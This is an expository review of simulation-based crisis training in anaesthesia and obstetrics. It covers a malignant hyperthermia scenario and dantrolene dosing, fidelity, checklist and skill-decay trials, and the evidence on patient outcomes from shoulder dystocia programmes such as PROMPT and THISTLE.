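Gaba, Howard and colleagues also published the outline of a malignant hyperthermia scenario with approximate times. A healthy patient has been given succinylcholine and is having a knee operation, with isoflurane maintaining the anaesthetic. Suppose the patient weighs 70 kg.

For the first five minutes everything is normal. Between minutes 5 and 15 the heart rate climbs to between 100 and 120, the blood pressure and temperature rise, and extra heartbeats appear. The surgeon remarks in passing that the leg is stiff. Meanwhile the patient's production of carbon dioxide doubles or triples. The level in exhaled gas depends roughly on production divided by ventilation:

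$$\text{CO}_2\ \text{level} \propto \frac{\text{CO}_2\ \text{production}}{\text{ventilation}}$$

If carbon dioxide production doubles and the ventilator settings stay the same, a reading of 40 mmHg rises to about 80. A trainee who sees it rising and increases ventilation by half will bring it down to about 53, so the problem looks like ordinary underventilation that is being corrected. The trainee has to ask why the patient needs so much more ventilation than before. The surgeon's remark about the stiff leg helps, because too little ventilation does not cause stiffness.

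Participants typically reach the diagnosis at about minute 15. The trainee should say it aloud, call for help and begin the standard treatment, while somebody else starts mixing dantrolene. Sangroula (2024), in *Case of Malignant Hyperthermia during emergency cesarean section*, gives a first dose of 2.5 mg per kilogram, slightly more than the 2 mg in the Japanese guideline. For this patient the calculation is

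$$70 \times 2.5 = 175\ \text{mg}, \qquad \frac{175}{20} = 8.75$$

so the team needs nine 20 mg vials and 540 ml of sterile water. (Sangroula's script gives eight vials for a 70 kg woman, but eight hold only 160 mg.) A newer formulation comes in 250 mg vials, and one of those would be enough. The median total dose needed to control an episode is 5.9 mg per kilogram, which would be 21 of the older vials, so whoever is mixing should expect to carry on after the first dose.

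From minute 15 to minute 30, the patient responds to what the team does. Dantrolene begins to reverse all the abnormalities, cooling slows the rise in temperature, and lidocaine stops the extra heartbeats.

To score the performance, an assessor needs critical performance elements, which are actions that experts agreed in advance are essential. The actions that Sangroula and Shanmuha expect suggest a list like this one, though a real list would need the experts' agreement:

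| Critical performance element | Counts as done when |
|---|---|
| Stop the trigger | The isoflurane is off |
| Call for help | Someone outside the room has received a clear request |
| Hyperventilate | Measured ventilation, on pure oxygen, is at least twice the normal rate |
| Give dantrolene | The patient has received at least 175 mg, dissolved in sterile water |
| Cool the patient | Cold fluids are running or ice packs are in place |
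| Check for high potassium | A blood sample has gone to the laboratory |

The wording for hyperventilation matters because teams commonly intend to do it but fail. *How do anaesthesiologists treat malignant hyperthermia in a full-scale anaesthesia simulator?* (Gardi, Christensen and colleagues, 2001) reports on 32 Danish teams, each with an anaesthetist and a nurse anaesthetist, who treated a simulated case. All 32 teams meant to hyperventilate the patient, but only 14 did, so an assessor who gave credit for the intention would have passed every team. Most of the problems arose in teams that had switched from the ventilator to squeezing a bag by hand.

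All the teams already knew they should hyperventilate, so telling them this in the debriefing would not help much. The instructor could say that the carbon dioxide stayed high after the switch to the bag and that this was worrying, then ask how the trainee was judging the ventilation. Perhaps squeezing the bag felt like taking control, or the trainee slowed down without noticing while answering questions. In either case, a sensible new plan is to stay on the ventilator, turn up its settings and have one person read out the carbon dioxide level.

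The other typical error is that nobody takes charge. In a malignant hyperthermia case, everyone might hear "we need dantrolene" and nobody start mixing it. Rudolph and colleagues quote a debriefing after a confused resuscitation. A trainee named Diana had been more or less leading but had never said so, for fear of seeming bossy or looking stupid. Her colleague Eliza had wanted her to lead but had not wanted to put her on the spot. The instructor suggested a sentence that others had used, in which the speaker offers to run the event and asks everyone else to help. Diana saw that this would not sound bossy. A reminder that teams need leaders would probably have helped less, since both already knew that.

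### Physical, functional and psychological fidelity

Physical fidelity is how closely a simulator looks and feels like the real thing. Functional fidelity is whether it responds correctly to what people do. Psychological fidelity is whether people notice, think and feel as they would in a real emergency. A simulator can be good in one respect and poor in another. *Review of Simulation in Pediatrics* (Ojha, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes simple mannequins that provide only a body while an instructor supplies the vital signs. If the instructor changes those signs correctly in response to treatment, functional fidelity can be high even though physical fidelity is low.

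Scenario writers can make up for some of a mannequin's physical limits. If its leg cannot stiffen, the surgeon can say that it has. Functional errors are more worrying because trainees may learn the wrong thing from them. In Gaba and Howard's outline, the temperature rises from about 36 °C to 42 °C within roughly ten minutes. The fastest rise that Sangroula gives for real patients is 1 °C in five minutes, so the simulated patient heats up about three times too fast. Speeding up the disease to fit it into half an hour is reasonable, but the instructor should tell the trainees. A scenario can also make treatment too easy. If a nurse announces at once that the dantrolene is ready, trainees don't find out how many people it takes to mix nine vials.

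Psychological fidelity depends partly on stress. Fanning and Gaba argue that adults learn best from events that move them emotionally, though they acknowledge that many participants already find simulation intimidating. Reproducing the absence of suspicion is much harder, because people who walk into a simulator expect something to go wrong. All 32 of Gardi and colleagues' teams diagnosed malignant hyperthermia, but that expectation may have helped them.

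Trials that compare cheap and expensive simulators mostly vary physical fidelity, so a finding that trainees learn just as much from the cheaper one does not mean that other kinds of fidelity are unimportant.

### Whether crisis skills carry over

No residency could rehearse every rare emergency, and there are some that nobody has foreseen. The argument for teaching general crisis skills is that teams fail in similar ways whatever is wrong with the patient. They call for help too late, lose track of who is doing what or hold on to the wrong diagnosis. A team that learns to avoid these failures in one emergency should do better in others. Gandotra and Santos cite research in which human error contributed to up to 70 per cent of critical events in anaesthesia. That figure includes wrong drugs and misused equipment, so better teamwork could presumably prevent a smaller share.

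The argument depends on somebody recognising the emergency, as do the rules for calling a supervisor. It also depends on the team having the specific knowledge it needs, because good leadership will not reverse malignant hyperthermia if nobody knows to give dantrolene. The team can get that knowledge by calling a colleague or reading a checklist, but only if the colleague knows the answer or the checklist covers the problem, which is least likely for emergencies that nobody anticipated.

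Simulation training also assumes that people will use these habits in emergencies unlike the ones they practised, but the evidence for this is mixed. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2000) describes a study in which clinicians who had trained on simulated malignant hyperthermia handled later simulated cases of it better than clinicians who had trained on anaphylaxis. If only general skills mattered, the topic of the training would have made no difference. The anaphylaxis training may still have helped clinicians handle malignant hyperthermia, but comparing two trained groups cannot show whether it did.

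Ojha and colleagues cite a more encouraging study in which an hour of CRM teaching helped residents take the critical first steps of a simulated paediatric resuscitation sooner. But those residents also rehearse resuscitation in standard courses, so the study does not show whether CRM teaching would help in an unfamiliar emergency. To test that, researchers would have to train one group on some emergencies, leave another group untrained, and test both on an emergency that neither had practised.

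## Experiments scored on the simulator

Most trials of simulation training set an easier test than an emergency nobody has practised. Researchers train one group and then compare scores in a later simulation, usually on the same simulator. Cook, Hatala and colleagues (2011), in *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education*, pooled 609 studies that compared simulation with no training. Nearly nine in ten measured only knowledge or skill in a test setting. To combine results from different scales, they divided the difference between trained and untrained scores by the standard deviation *s*, which describes how widely scores vary between people:

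$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{trained}} - \bar{x}_{\text{untrained}}}{s}$$

If scores follow a normal curve, an effect size of 1 means the average trained person did better than about 84 per cent of untrained people.

| Outcome in a test setting | All studies | Randomised trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Time taken | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| Technique, such as an examiner's rating | 1.09 | 0.98 |
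| Result, such as whether the procedure succeeded | 1.18 | 0.76 |

The figures for all studies are probably too high, because 405 of the 609 had no comparison group. Those 405 studies tested the same people before and after a course, so the gain includes anything participants learned at work or from the first test. The effects in the randomised studies are still large, and only 4 per cent of all outcomes failed to show a benefit. Cook and colleagues saw little need for more studies comparing simulation with no training. Their group also pooled studies that made more useful comparisons. Cook, Brydges and colleagues compared simulation with other teaching in *Comparative effectiveness of technology-enhanced simulation versus other instructional methods*, and *Comparative effectiveness of instructional design features in simulation-based education* (2013) compared one kind of simulation with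 another.

Rare emergencies make up only part of the 2011 evidence. The largest group, 158 studies, covered training in keyhole surgery, while 87 covered resuscitation or trauma care and 33 covered communication and teamwork. Only 109 of the 690 skill measures used a different simulator from the one in the course. Training appeared to make technique worse in seven studies, and in two of those, trainees learned one operation and were tested on another.

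### Simulation against lectures and written cases

*Using Simulation Education With Deliberate Practice to Teach Leadership and Resource Management* (2014) reports a trial of CRM teaching with 52 third-year internal medicine residents, all of whom had led at least five resuscitations. In a first simulated case, 41 of them could not get air into the mannequin. Anaesthetists arrived, but none of these residents asked them to take over, and the simulated patient died every time. Half the residents then had four hours of practice and feedback in the simulator, and the other half four hours of lectures on the same skills. Six months later, each resident led another simulated resuscitation.

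All 26 residents in the simulation group assigned tasks to the team, compared with 7 of 26 in the lecture group. Twenty asked the team for suggestions, compared with five. The simulation group was no better at ventilation, with 19 residents failing at it, compared with 16 in the lecture group. But everyone in the simulation group handed ventilation over to an anaesthetist, while 19 of the lecture group kept trying to do it themselves.

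This is a large effect on the behaviour the course taught, measured six months later. It is less clear how much would carry over to a real ward. The two anaesthetists and the nurse on the team had instructions to provide the help the resident requested. A resident with four extra hours of simulation had more chance to learn that little happens in the simulator until the leader asks. Real anaesthetists would probably take over a failing airway without being asked.

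Conventional teaching did better in a small trial in Wuhan. Wang, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-driven virtual standardized patients combined with scenario-based simulation in anesthesiology training*, randomly assigned 60 trainees to three groups. Each group had 16 hours of teaching that covered slow heart rate and low blood pressure during surgery. One group had conventional teaching, including discussion of written cases. The second replaced some of that discussion with high-fidelity simulation and debriefing. The third had the same simulation but also replaced four hours of discussion with conversations with a virtual patient on a computer. A large language model generated the patient's words, while fixed scripts controlled the vital signs and the feedback.

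Two assessors who did not know which group each trainee was in scored videos of the trainees managing a similar simulated case. The average scores out of 100 were 78.0 for conventional teaching, 80.4 for simulation and 88.2 for simulation with the virtual patient. The virtual patient group scored 7.8 points higher than the group with simulation alone (95 per cent confidence interval 4.1 to 11.5), which is a lot for four hours of teaching. However, the virtual patient sessions resembled the test. In both, the trainee worked alone with simulated colleagues while vital signs followed a script. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the gain may partly reflect practice at this kind of scenario, and they did not test anyone months later or at work.

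The 2.4-point gap between simulation and conventional teaching could easily be due to chance, although adjusting for starting scores raises it to 5.2 points. That is a small gain for high-fidelity simulation, especially as the test took place in a simulated operating theatre. Simulation also cost more than twice as much per trainee as conventional teaching.

### Elaborate and simple mannequins

In shoulder dystocia, the baby's head is born but a shoulder gets stuck behind the mother's pelvic bone. Pulling too hard can injure the nerves of the baby's arm. A 2006 trial by Crofts and colleagues compared high-fidelity and low-fidelity mannequins for teaching staff to free the shoulder (results tabulated in Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025, *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*). After training, 94 per cent of the 64 people in the high-fidelity group delivered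 the simulated baby, compared with 72 per cent of the 68 in the low-fidelity group. The high-fidelity group also used less total force, a measure that combines how hard and how long they pulled (2,030 newton-seconds against 2,916). But only 22 per cent of them called for a paediatrician, compared with 47 per cent of the low-fidelity group.

The groups differed in where they trained as well as in which mannequin they used. According to the trial's entry in ISRCTN, a register of clinical trials, the low-fidelity group trained in their own hospitals and the high-fidelity group at a simulation centre in Bristol. Measuring force requires a mannequin with sensors, so the high-fidelity group probably took the test on equipment they already knew. Still, a mannequin that registers force can teach people to pull gently in a way that a simple doll cannot. This may be why the result differs from the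 small trials in which residents learned intubation and epidurals about as well on simple models.

### Checklists in simulated crises

Researchers have also used simulators to test crisis checklists. In 2013 Arriaga and colleagues ran 106 simulated surgical crises with 17 operating-theatre teams from three institutions. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its cases and worked from memory in the others. Teams missed 6 per cent of the essential steps with checklists and 23 per cent without, and every team did better with them. Each team served as its own comparison, so differences in skill or familiarity with the simulator are unlikely to explain the result. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a similar result from a simulated surgical ward, where an aid reduced missed steps from 33 to 10 per cent.

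In *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* (2022), Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues adapted Arriaga's checklists for German doctors, mostly residents, on an intensive care course. Eighty teams managed 240 simulated cardiac emergencies, and half the teams received the checklists just before starting. Access to the checklists reduced wrong or missing steps by 9 percentage points. Teams that had them did not use them in 41 of their 120 cases and opened the wrong one in five more. In those five, they did worse than teams without checklists.

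When teams used the right checklist, they got 43 per cent of steps wrong, compared with 60 per cent for teams without one. This larger gap is weaker evidence, because a team that finds the right page under pressure may have been better organised to begin with. The 9-point figure compares the teams as randomised and is closer to what a hospital could expect from handing out the folder. Staff also leave such aids unused in real emergencies. *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?* (Clebone, Klock and colleagues, 2025) surveyed an anaesthesia department about the reasons.

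A trial in primary care clinics, *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, found almost no benefit from checklists. Teams struggled to connect or turn on the oxygen in 10 per cent of the cases that needed it, and misused the adrenaline auto-injector in 76 per cent, an error that a reminder to give adrenaline would not correct.

*Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia* tested 15 pairs of residents. Pairs with a poster or an app scored higher than pairs without an aid, but no pair in either condition missed an essential item.

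### How much practice is enough

In *An investigation into emergency medicine resident cricothyrotomy competency* (2023), Turner, Stewart and colleagues timed 69 first-year residents as they repeated a cricothyroidotomy on a model. The average time fell from 75 to 41 seconds over the first six attempts and then levelled off. Three attempts, the ACGME minimum, are therefore too few to reach full speed on this model. Residents' confidence did not predict their speed. The study had no comparison group and measured performance only by speed, so it does not show how many attempts a resident needs to be safe with a patient. *Beyond the numbers*, a commentary on the study, highlights how much residents differed in the number of attempts they needed, which is an argument against any fixed minimum.

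Mastery learning replaces the fixed number with a fixed standard, and each trainee practises until reaching it. *Simulation‐Based Mastery Learning Improves Emergency Medicine Residents' Ability to Perform Emergency Cricothyrotomy* (Loke, Rogers and Salzman, 2026) set the standard at 26 of 27 checklist items. None of the 56 residents met it at the start. About ten weeks after a 30-minute practice session, 33 met it, and the other 23 passed after another half hour of practice.

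### How quickly skills fade

Five months later, 40 of the 56 residents (71 per cent) still met that standard. The other 16 fell short, but the average score was still about 26, and all 56 residents inserted the tube, connected the bag and checked the tube's position. The item they missed most often was gathering extra intubation supplies. How fast a skill seems to fade therefore depends partly on how strict the pass mark is.

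*Management of shoulder dystocia* (2007) found no decline in skill in the year after training. Midwives and doctors from six UK hospitals attended a 40-minute workshop. Before it, 49 per cent could deliver the simulated baby. Afterwards, 82 per cent could at three weeks, 84 per cent at six months and 85 per cent at a year. (The count given for the last figure, 75 of 82, is 91 per cent.) However, each test was also a practice session, and people who failed at three weeks were offered more training. Only 82 of the original 122 participants took the final test, and those who stayed away may have been less sure of their skills.

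Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, reviewed 37 studies of doctors' practical skills. Only two followed people for more than a year. The results vary widely, partly because the studies tested different skills against different standards:

| Skill | About six months after training | A year or more after training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery in shoulder dystocia | No decline | No decline at one year | *Management of shoulder dystocia* |
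| Cricothyroidotomy, checklist | 71% still meet the standard at five months | Not tested | Loke and colleagues |
| Cricothyroidotomy, speed | Not tested | Slower at first, then faster than before | Turner and colleagues |
| Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) | No decline | Decline at one year without a refresher | Al Jadidi (2023), in Oskar and colleagues |
| Paediatric resuscitation | Decline begins | All benefit gone by four years | Ansquer (2019), in Oskar and colleagues |

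A hospital choosing how often to retrain staff should consider the whole period between sessions, because the emergency can arrive at any point in it. Suppose that every session brings everyone up to standard, and that the share still at standard then falls by a constant proportion each month, *k*. The average share at standard over an interval of *T* months is

$$\frac{1-e^{-kT}}{kT}$$

Loke and colleagues' result gives *k* ≈ 0.067. With retraining every six months, an average of 82 per cent of residents would be at standard when an emergency occurred. With annual retraining, the average would be 69 per cent, and by the end of the year 45 per cent would be at standard. These figures are only a rough guide, because a single follow-up test cannot show whether skills fade at a constant rate.

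Six months is a reasonable interval for a procedure that staff found hard to learn. The shoulder dystocia study recommends annual training for people who were already proficient, and more frequent practice for the others until they acquire the skill. Two randomised trials in Oskar and colleagues' review also support a refresher within six months. In Al Jadidi's trial, staff who had a refresher at six months retained their CPR technique better at one year than those who did not. In Coggins's trial, staff who had a refresher at four months started a mechanical CPR device faster at six months. Refreshers can probably be short, because Turner and colleagues' residents began each new year slowly but needed only a few attempts to beat their earlier times.

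### Telling learning from familiarity

A randomised experiment can show that a course improved performance in a later simulation. It does not show that the improvement carries over to patient care, because no patients were involved. Papageorgiou and colleagues describe obstetric programmes that improved simulated performance without a measurable benefit to patients.

Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the simulator, such as knowing where to feel for the mannequin's pulse or expecting the patient to deteriorate ten minutes in. In the primary care trial, which was about checklists, the median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first scenario to 96 in the second. Those teams were practising in their own clinics, so learning to work the oxygen supply there would help a real patient. If they had practised on unfamiliar equipment in a simulation centre, the same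 improvement might have been useless at work.

To account for familiarity with the simulator, a trial needs a comparison group that spends just as long in it practising something else. In the malignant hyperthermia study that APSF described, the comparison group trained on simulated anaphylaxis. Familiarity with the mannequin therefore could not explain why the malignant hyperthermia group did better, although they may have done so because they remembered the script.

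A fuller trial would have three groups. One would practise malignant hyperthermia in the simulator, another would practise an unrelated emergency in it, and a third would learn about malignant hyperthermia without it. Everyone would first have the same introduction to the equipment. If the groups then scored 80, 66 and 60 on a simulated case of malignant hyperthermia, the 14-point gap between the first two could not come from general familiarity with the simulator, because both had spent equal time in it. Comparing only the first and third groups would have put the benefit of simulation at 20 points.

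The researchers would then repeat the test on an unfamiliar simulator, with a different patient history and different early signs. If the 14-point gap shrank to 4, most of the original advantage would have depended on the particular script or equipment. Participants would also be less likely to expect an emergency if the researchers ran an unannounced drill in their own operating theatre several months later. Measuring transfer would still require observers to compare how trained and untrained staff treat real patients. Malignant hyperthermia is too rare for that, so researchers have to study more common emergencies.

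## What happened to patients after staff were trained

Individual staff members rarely see shoulder dystocia, but a hospital has enough cases for researchers to measure what happens to patients. Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury and Tears III°/IV°*, give its rate as 2 to 3 per cent of births worldwide, so a maternity unit with 3,000 births a year could expect 60 to 90 cases.

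Pulling on the baby's head while the shoulder is stuck can stretch or tear the brachial plexus, the nerves running from the neck into the arm, and leave the arm weak or paralysed. Waiting is also dangerous, because the baby may run short of oxygen. The first step is usually McRoberts' manoeuvre, in which staff bend the mother's thighs back against her belly to tilt the pelvis. An assistant can also press down just above the pubic bone. If that fails, the midwife or doctor reaches inside to turn the baby's shoulders or bring out the rear arm first.

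Staff have to be ready for shoulder dystocia at every birth, because known risk factors, such as a large baby or a mother with diabetes, predict it poorly. But when Dahlberg, Nelson and colleagues surveyed trained maternity staff in Linköping, Sweden, three times between 2011 and 2016, between 32 and 39 per cent said each time that they had never faced it (*Ten years of simulation-based shoulder dystocia training*, 2018).

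### The Bristol results

The best-known course is PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training), which a team at Southmead Hospital in Bristol introduced in 2000. Midwives, obstetricians and anaesthetists train together for a day each year, normally in their own unit with their own equipment. They rehearse emergencies including heavy bleeding, seizures and shoulder dystocia.

In 2008 Draycott and colleagues compared births in Bristol before and after the training began. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* (Lawson, Smith and McCue, 2020) reports their finding that 9.3 per cent of babies with shoulder dystocia were injured at birth before training and 2.3 per cent afterwards, a relative risk of 0.25 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57). Staff used McRoberts' manoeuvre in 29 per cent of cases before training and 87 per cent afterwards.

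*Prevention of brachial plexus injury* extends the Bristol series to 12 years. Nerve injuries fell from 24 in 324 dystocias (7.4 per cent) before training to 6 in 262 (2.3 per cent) soon after it began and 7 in 562 (1.2 per cent) in the late period. In that late period, staff used at least one recognised manoeuvre in all but one case, and no baby had a nerve injury that lasted more than 12 months. The 2008 study gave a higher pre-training rate of 9.3 per cent, also from 324 dystocias, but that figure may have included broken bones as well.

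The first drop is unlikely to be due to chance. At the old rate of injury per birth, there would have been about 20 nerve injuries in the early training period instead of six. Babies in Bristol also did better on measures that don't depend on how staff diagnose dystocia. According to Lawson and colleagues, the rate of brain damage from lack of oxygen fell from 27 to 14 per 10,000 births. The rate of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from 87 to 45 per 10,000.

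Still, this study compares one hospital with its own past, so anything else that improved there between the late 1990s and the early 2000s would show up as a benefit of training. The people who designed the course also worked there, and they were presumably unusually keen to make it work.

### When the denominator changes

Other hospitals have reported similar improvements, but they usually divide the number of injured babies by the number of diagnosed dystocias. Training can change both numbers. Staff who have just practised the emergency are more likely to recognise a mild case and record it, and babies in mild cases are rarely hurt.

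Suppose a hospital has 10,000 births, 50 recorded dystocias and five nerve injuries, so the injury rate is 10 per cent. After a course, staff record 100 dystocias in the next 10,000 births, and five babies are again hurt. The injury rate has halved to 5 per cent, but no baby has benefited. Dividing by births avoids this problem:

$$\frac{\text{injuries}}{\text{births}} = \frac{\text{diagnosed dystocias}}{\text{births}} \times \frac{\text{injuries}}{\text{diagnosed dystocias}}$$

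If the first factor on the right doubles and the second halves, the risk to a baby stays the same. The table gives both rates for four hospitals. The birth numbers for Bristol come from the 2025 review by Papageorgiou and colleagues, and those for Galveston are derived from the published percentages.

| Hospital and period | Births | Diagnosed dystocias per 1,000 births | Injuries per 100 dystocias | Injuries per 10,000 births |
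|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bristol, before | 15,908 | 20.4 | 7.4 | 15.1 |
| Bristol, early training | 13,117 | 20.0 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Bristol, late training | 17,073 | 32.9 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Linköping, before | 11,064 | 1.0 | 73 | 7.2 |
| Linköping, first four years | 11,122 | 1.8 | 40 | 7.2 |
| Linköping, next four years | 11,667 | 2.5 | 17 | 4.3 |
| Hannover, before | 18,031 | 2.7 | 14.6 | 3.9 |
| Hannover, after | 4,609 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
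| Galveston, before (includes broken collarbones) | about 2,900 | 22 | 21 | 45 |
| Galveston, after (includes broken collarbones) | about 2,800 | 39 | 4.6 | 18 |

Bristol's first improvement holds up when injuries are counted per birth. They fell by about 70 per cent soon after training began, while staff diagnosed dystocia as often as before. Most of the later improvement disappears on this measure. Injuries per diagnosed dystocia nearly halved again, but diagnoses had risen by almost two-thirds, and injuries per birth barely changed.

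The clearest example of the problem is Linköping, where the hospital made a simulation course compulsory in 2008 and staff repeated it every year and a half. In the four years before the course, 8 of 11 babies with a diagnosed dystocia had a nerve injury. That rate, 73 per cent, is so high that staff were probably recording dystocia mainly when a baby was hurt. In the first four years after the course began, they recorded 20 dystocias and again 8 nerve injuries, so the rate per dystocia nearly halved although the number of injured babies did not change.

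The number fell to five in the following four years, which could easily be chance. Injuries that were still present at six months numbered one, one and two in the three periods. Dahlberg and colleagues describe the course as one of nine changes in the hospital's obstetric care. Over the same years caesareans fell from 17 to 11 per cent of births and vacuum deliveries from 9 to 6 per cent, so many things besides the course might have affected injuries.

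Hannover Medical School introduced PROMPT in November 2017. Diagnosed dystocias nearly doubled as a share of births, and injuries fell from 7 in 48 dystocias to 1 in 23. As a share of all births, injuries fell from about 0.039 to 0.022 per cent. At the earlier rate per birth, the 4,609 births after training would have produced 1.8 injuries on average, with about a 47 per cent chance of one or none. Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that PROMPT reduces permanent nerve injuries, but the hospital had only one permanent injury in the 14 years before training and none in the two years after it.

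In Hannover's dystocia cases, four of 23 babies were short of oxygen after training, compared with three of 48 before it. All had recovered at one year. Better recognition may have added cases that staff would once have missed. The numbers are too small to suggest that training harmed anyone, but the claim of benefit rests on numbers that are no larger.

The newest of these studies comes from Galveston, Texas. In *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries at an Academic Institution*, Saylor, Dria and colleagues (2026) compared ten months before a programme of reading, videos and drills with ten months after it. Nerve injuries and broken collarbones fell from 13 in 63 dystocias to 5 in 108, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). As a share of all deliveries, they fell from 0.45 to 0.18 per cent, but this drop is much less certain (p = 0.097).

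The Galveston result is more promising than Hannover's because the number of injured babies fell substantially. However, the hospital began the programme after its newborn intensive care unit raised concerns about rising injuries in 2023. Injury counts vary from year to year, so a hospital that starts training after a bad year can expect a better one even if the training has no effect.

Small hospitals cannot easily escape these problems by waiting for more data. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the injury rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, each period needs roughly

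$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

births. To detect a halving from Bristol's original 15 injuries per 10,000 births, that is about 31,000 births before training and 31,000 after it. From Hannover's 3.9 per 10,000, it is about 120,000 in each period, or 40 years at a hospital with 3,000 births a year. By then, much else about childbirth would have changed.

Injury rates per birth can also mislead, because most of these counts include only injuries that staff linked to a diagnosed dystocia. If training leads staff to record dystocias they would previously have missed, it may add injuries to the count and hide a real improvement. The better measure is the share of all newborns who have a nerve injury, whether or not staff recorded a dystocia.

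### The Scottish trial

The THISTLE trial aimed to test whether other hospitals could reproduce Bristol's results. In the trial's protocol, *THISTLE*, Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues (2017) explain that most of the earlier evidence came from single units, often enthusiastic early adopters. They considered it unethical to deny some hospitals the training altogether, so they used a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually receives the training, but at a randomly assigned time.

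Twelve Scottish maternity units took part, in three groups of four that were due to start six months apart. Each unit sent two midwives, an obstetrician and an anaesthetist on a two-day course. These four then had to train their colleagues back at the unit, ideally all of them within a year. During the rollout, the researchers could compare trained units with units still waiting, which let them separate the effect of training from changes affecting the whole country. A before-and-after study cannot do this.

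The outcome was the share of full-term babies with an Apgar score below 7 five minutes after birth. Staff score a newborn from 0 to 10 on colour, pulse, reflexes, muscle tone and breathing. Low scores are far more common than nerve injuries, so the trial could detect smaller effects. But they have many causes, so better handling of shoulder dystocia would prevent only some low scores.

In *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*, Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues report that 1,291 babies had a low score among 87,204 births. The rate rose from 1.32 per cent before training to 1.59 per cent afterwards. Scores may have been worsening anyway, and the researchers adjusted for this in two analyses.

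The first analysis treated each unit as trained from its allocated date, although some units started early, others started late, and two never started. The odds of a low score were 21 per cent lower after training, but the confidence interval just included no effect (odds ratio 0.79, 0.63 to 1.01). The second analysis used the actual starting dates, and the apparent benefit disappeared (odds ratio 1.01, 0.84 to 1.22).

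If training had caused the improvement in the first analysis, using the real dates should have made it clearer, because babies born in units that had not yet trained anyone would no longer count as exposed to training. But the second analysis loses some of the protection of randomisation, because units that start promptly may differ from those that delay. In *Understanding the Implementation of Effective Intrapartum Training*, Collins (2021) studied four of the Scottish units and found that the smaller ones, where staff had more positive attitudes to safety, started earlier.

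Bristol's figures had suggested that PROMPT might halve the rate of low Apgar scores. Both analyses make an effect that large unlikely for PROMPT as Scottish hospitals delivered it, but neither rules out a modest benefit. The trial did not measure nerve injuries, so Bristol's result for those may still be right.

### Other randomised evidence

A Dutch trial, TOSTI, did count injuries from shoulder dystocia. Maternity teams in the intervention group attended a one-day course at a simulation centre. Dahlberg and colleagues report that the training did not reduce obstetric complications overall. That category combined low Apgar scores, severe bleeding, injury from shoulder dystocia, seizures and brain damage from lack of oxygen. The odds of injury from shoulder dystocia alone were half as high in the intervention group (odds ratio 0.50, 0.25 to 0.99).

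This result agrees with Bristol's, and this time the comparison group was randomised. But the confidence interval almost reaches 1, and dystocia was one of five complications. If training had no effect on any of them and they varied independently, the chance of at least one statistically significant difference would still be 23 per cent. The result makes it more likely that rehearsing dystocia prevents injuries, but does not prove it.

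However, more women in the trial's trained group received over four units of blood, and more had treatment to block the arteries supplying the womb or surgery to remove it. According to a 2025 review by Papageorgiou and colleagues, the Dutch researchers' explanation was that the course had encouraged staff to treat bleeding more actively. For that reason, the Dutch researchers left severe bleeding out of the patient outcomes in a later cost-effectiveness model. The model predicted that a course with three refreshers would prevent about 11 adverse outcomes per 1,000 births.

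Early treatment of heavy bleeding can save lives, so the explanation is plausible. But removing a woman's womb unnecessarily does her serious harm, and a count of procedures cannot show whether they were necessary. Leaving out the complication that became more common also makes the training look better than it did in the original comparison.

Cochrane's *The effects of interactive training of healthcare providers* covers randomised trials, up to March 2019, of training for any life-threatening hospital emergency, not only obstetric ones. It includes 11 trials with about 2,000 staff and more than 300,000 patients. Nine of the trials were in maternal or newborn care. The reviewers could not combine the results because the trials measured such different things. They concluded that training may make little or no difference to whether resuscitated patients survive to leave hospital. They rated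 the certainty of the evidence as low for this outcome and very low for other patient outcomes.

The survival finding comes from a single study of 98 events. If those were resuscitations, divided equally between trained and untrained staff, and about half the patients survived, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in survival would extend roughly 20 percentage points either way. A study of that size would probably fail to detect a benefit even if training saved one more patient in ten. The review therefore gives reason to doubt confident claims of benefit, but it is weak evidence that training has no effect.

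Some obstacles to better care have little to do with how well staff learn. *Effects of emergency obstetric care training on maternal and perinatal outcomes* describes a study by Varghese and colleagues that compared four trained sites with four untrained ones. Knowledge and skills improved with training, but the recognition and management of real complications did not. Trained staff left, and drugs and other supplies arrived irregularly.

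### Did Scotland give the course a fair test?

Supporters of PROMPT argue that THISTLE tested a diluted version of it. They have good evidence that delivery was uneven. Some units left out the session on monitoring the baby's heartbeat, and several left out shoulder dystocia. *PROMPT Wales project* (Renwick, Hookes and colleagues, 2021) reports that Scottish units trained between 24 and 365 staff each in the first year. The trial team could not obtain staff totals, so the share of staff trained is unknown, but they thought units were unlikely to have reached the 90 to 95 per cent seen in more successful programmes. Collins found that staff struggled to get time off for the course and that units relied too heavily on goodwill to run it.

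It is harder to show that this is why the trial found no benefit. If the course worked but took time to spread through a unit, low Apgar scores should have become less common the longer the unit ran it, but they did not, even after two years (p = 0.86). This is only a partial test, because a unit could have run an incomplete course for a few people the whole time. The Cochrane reviewers also checked whether results were better in trials that trained more of the staff, trained professions together or trained them on site. They found no clear pattern, but with only 11 very different trials they could easily have missed one.

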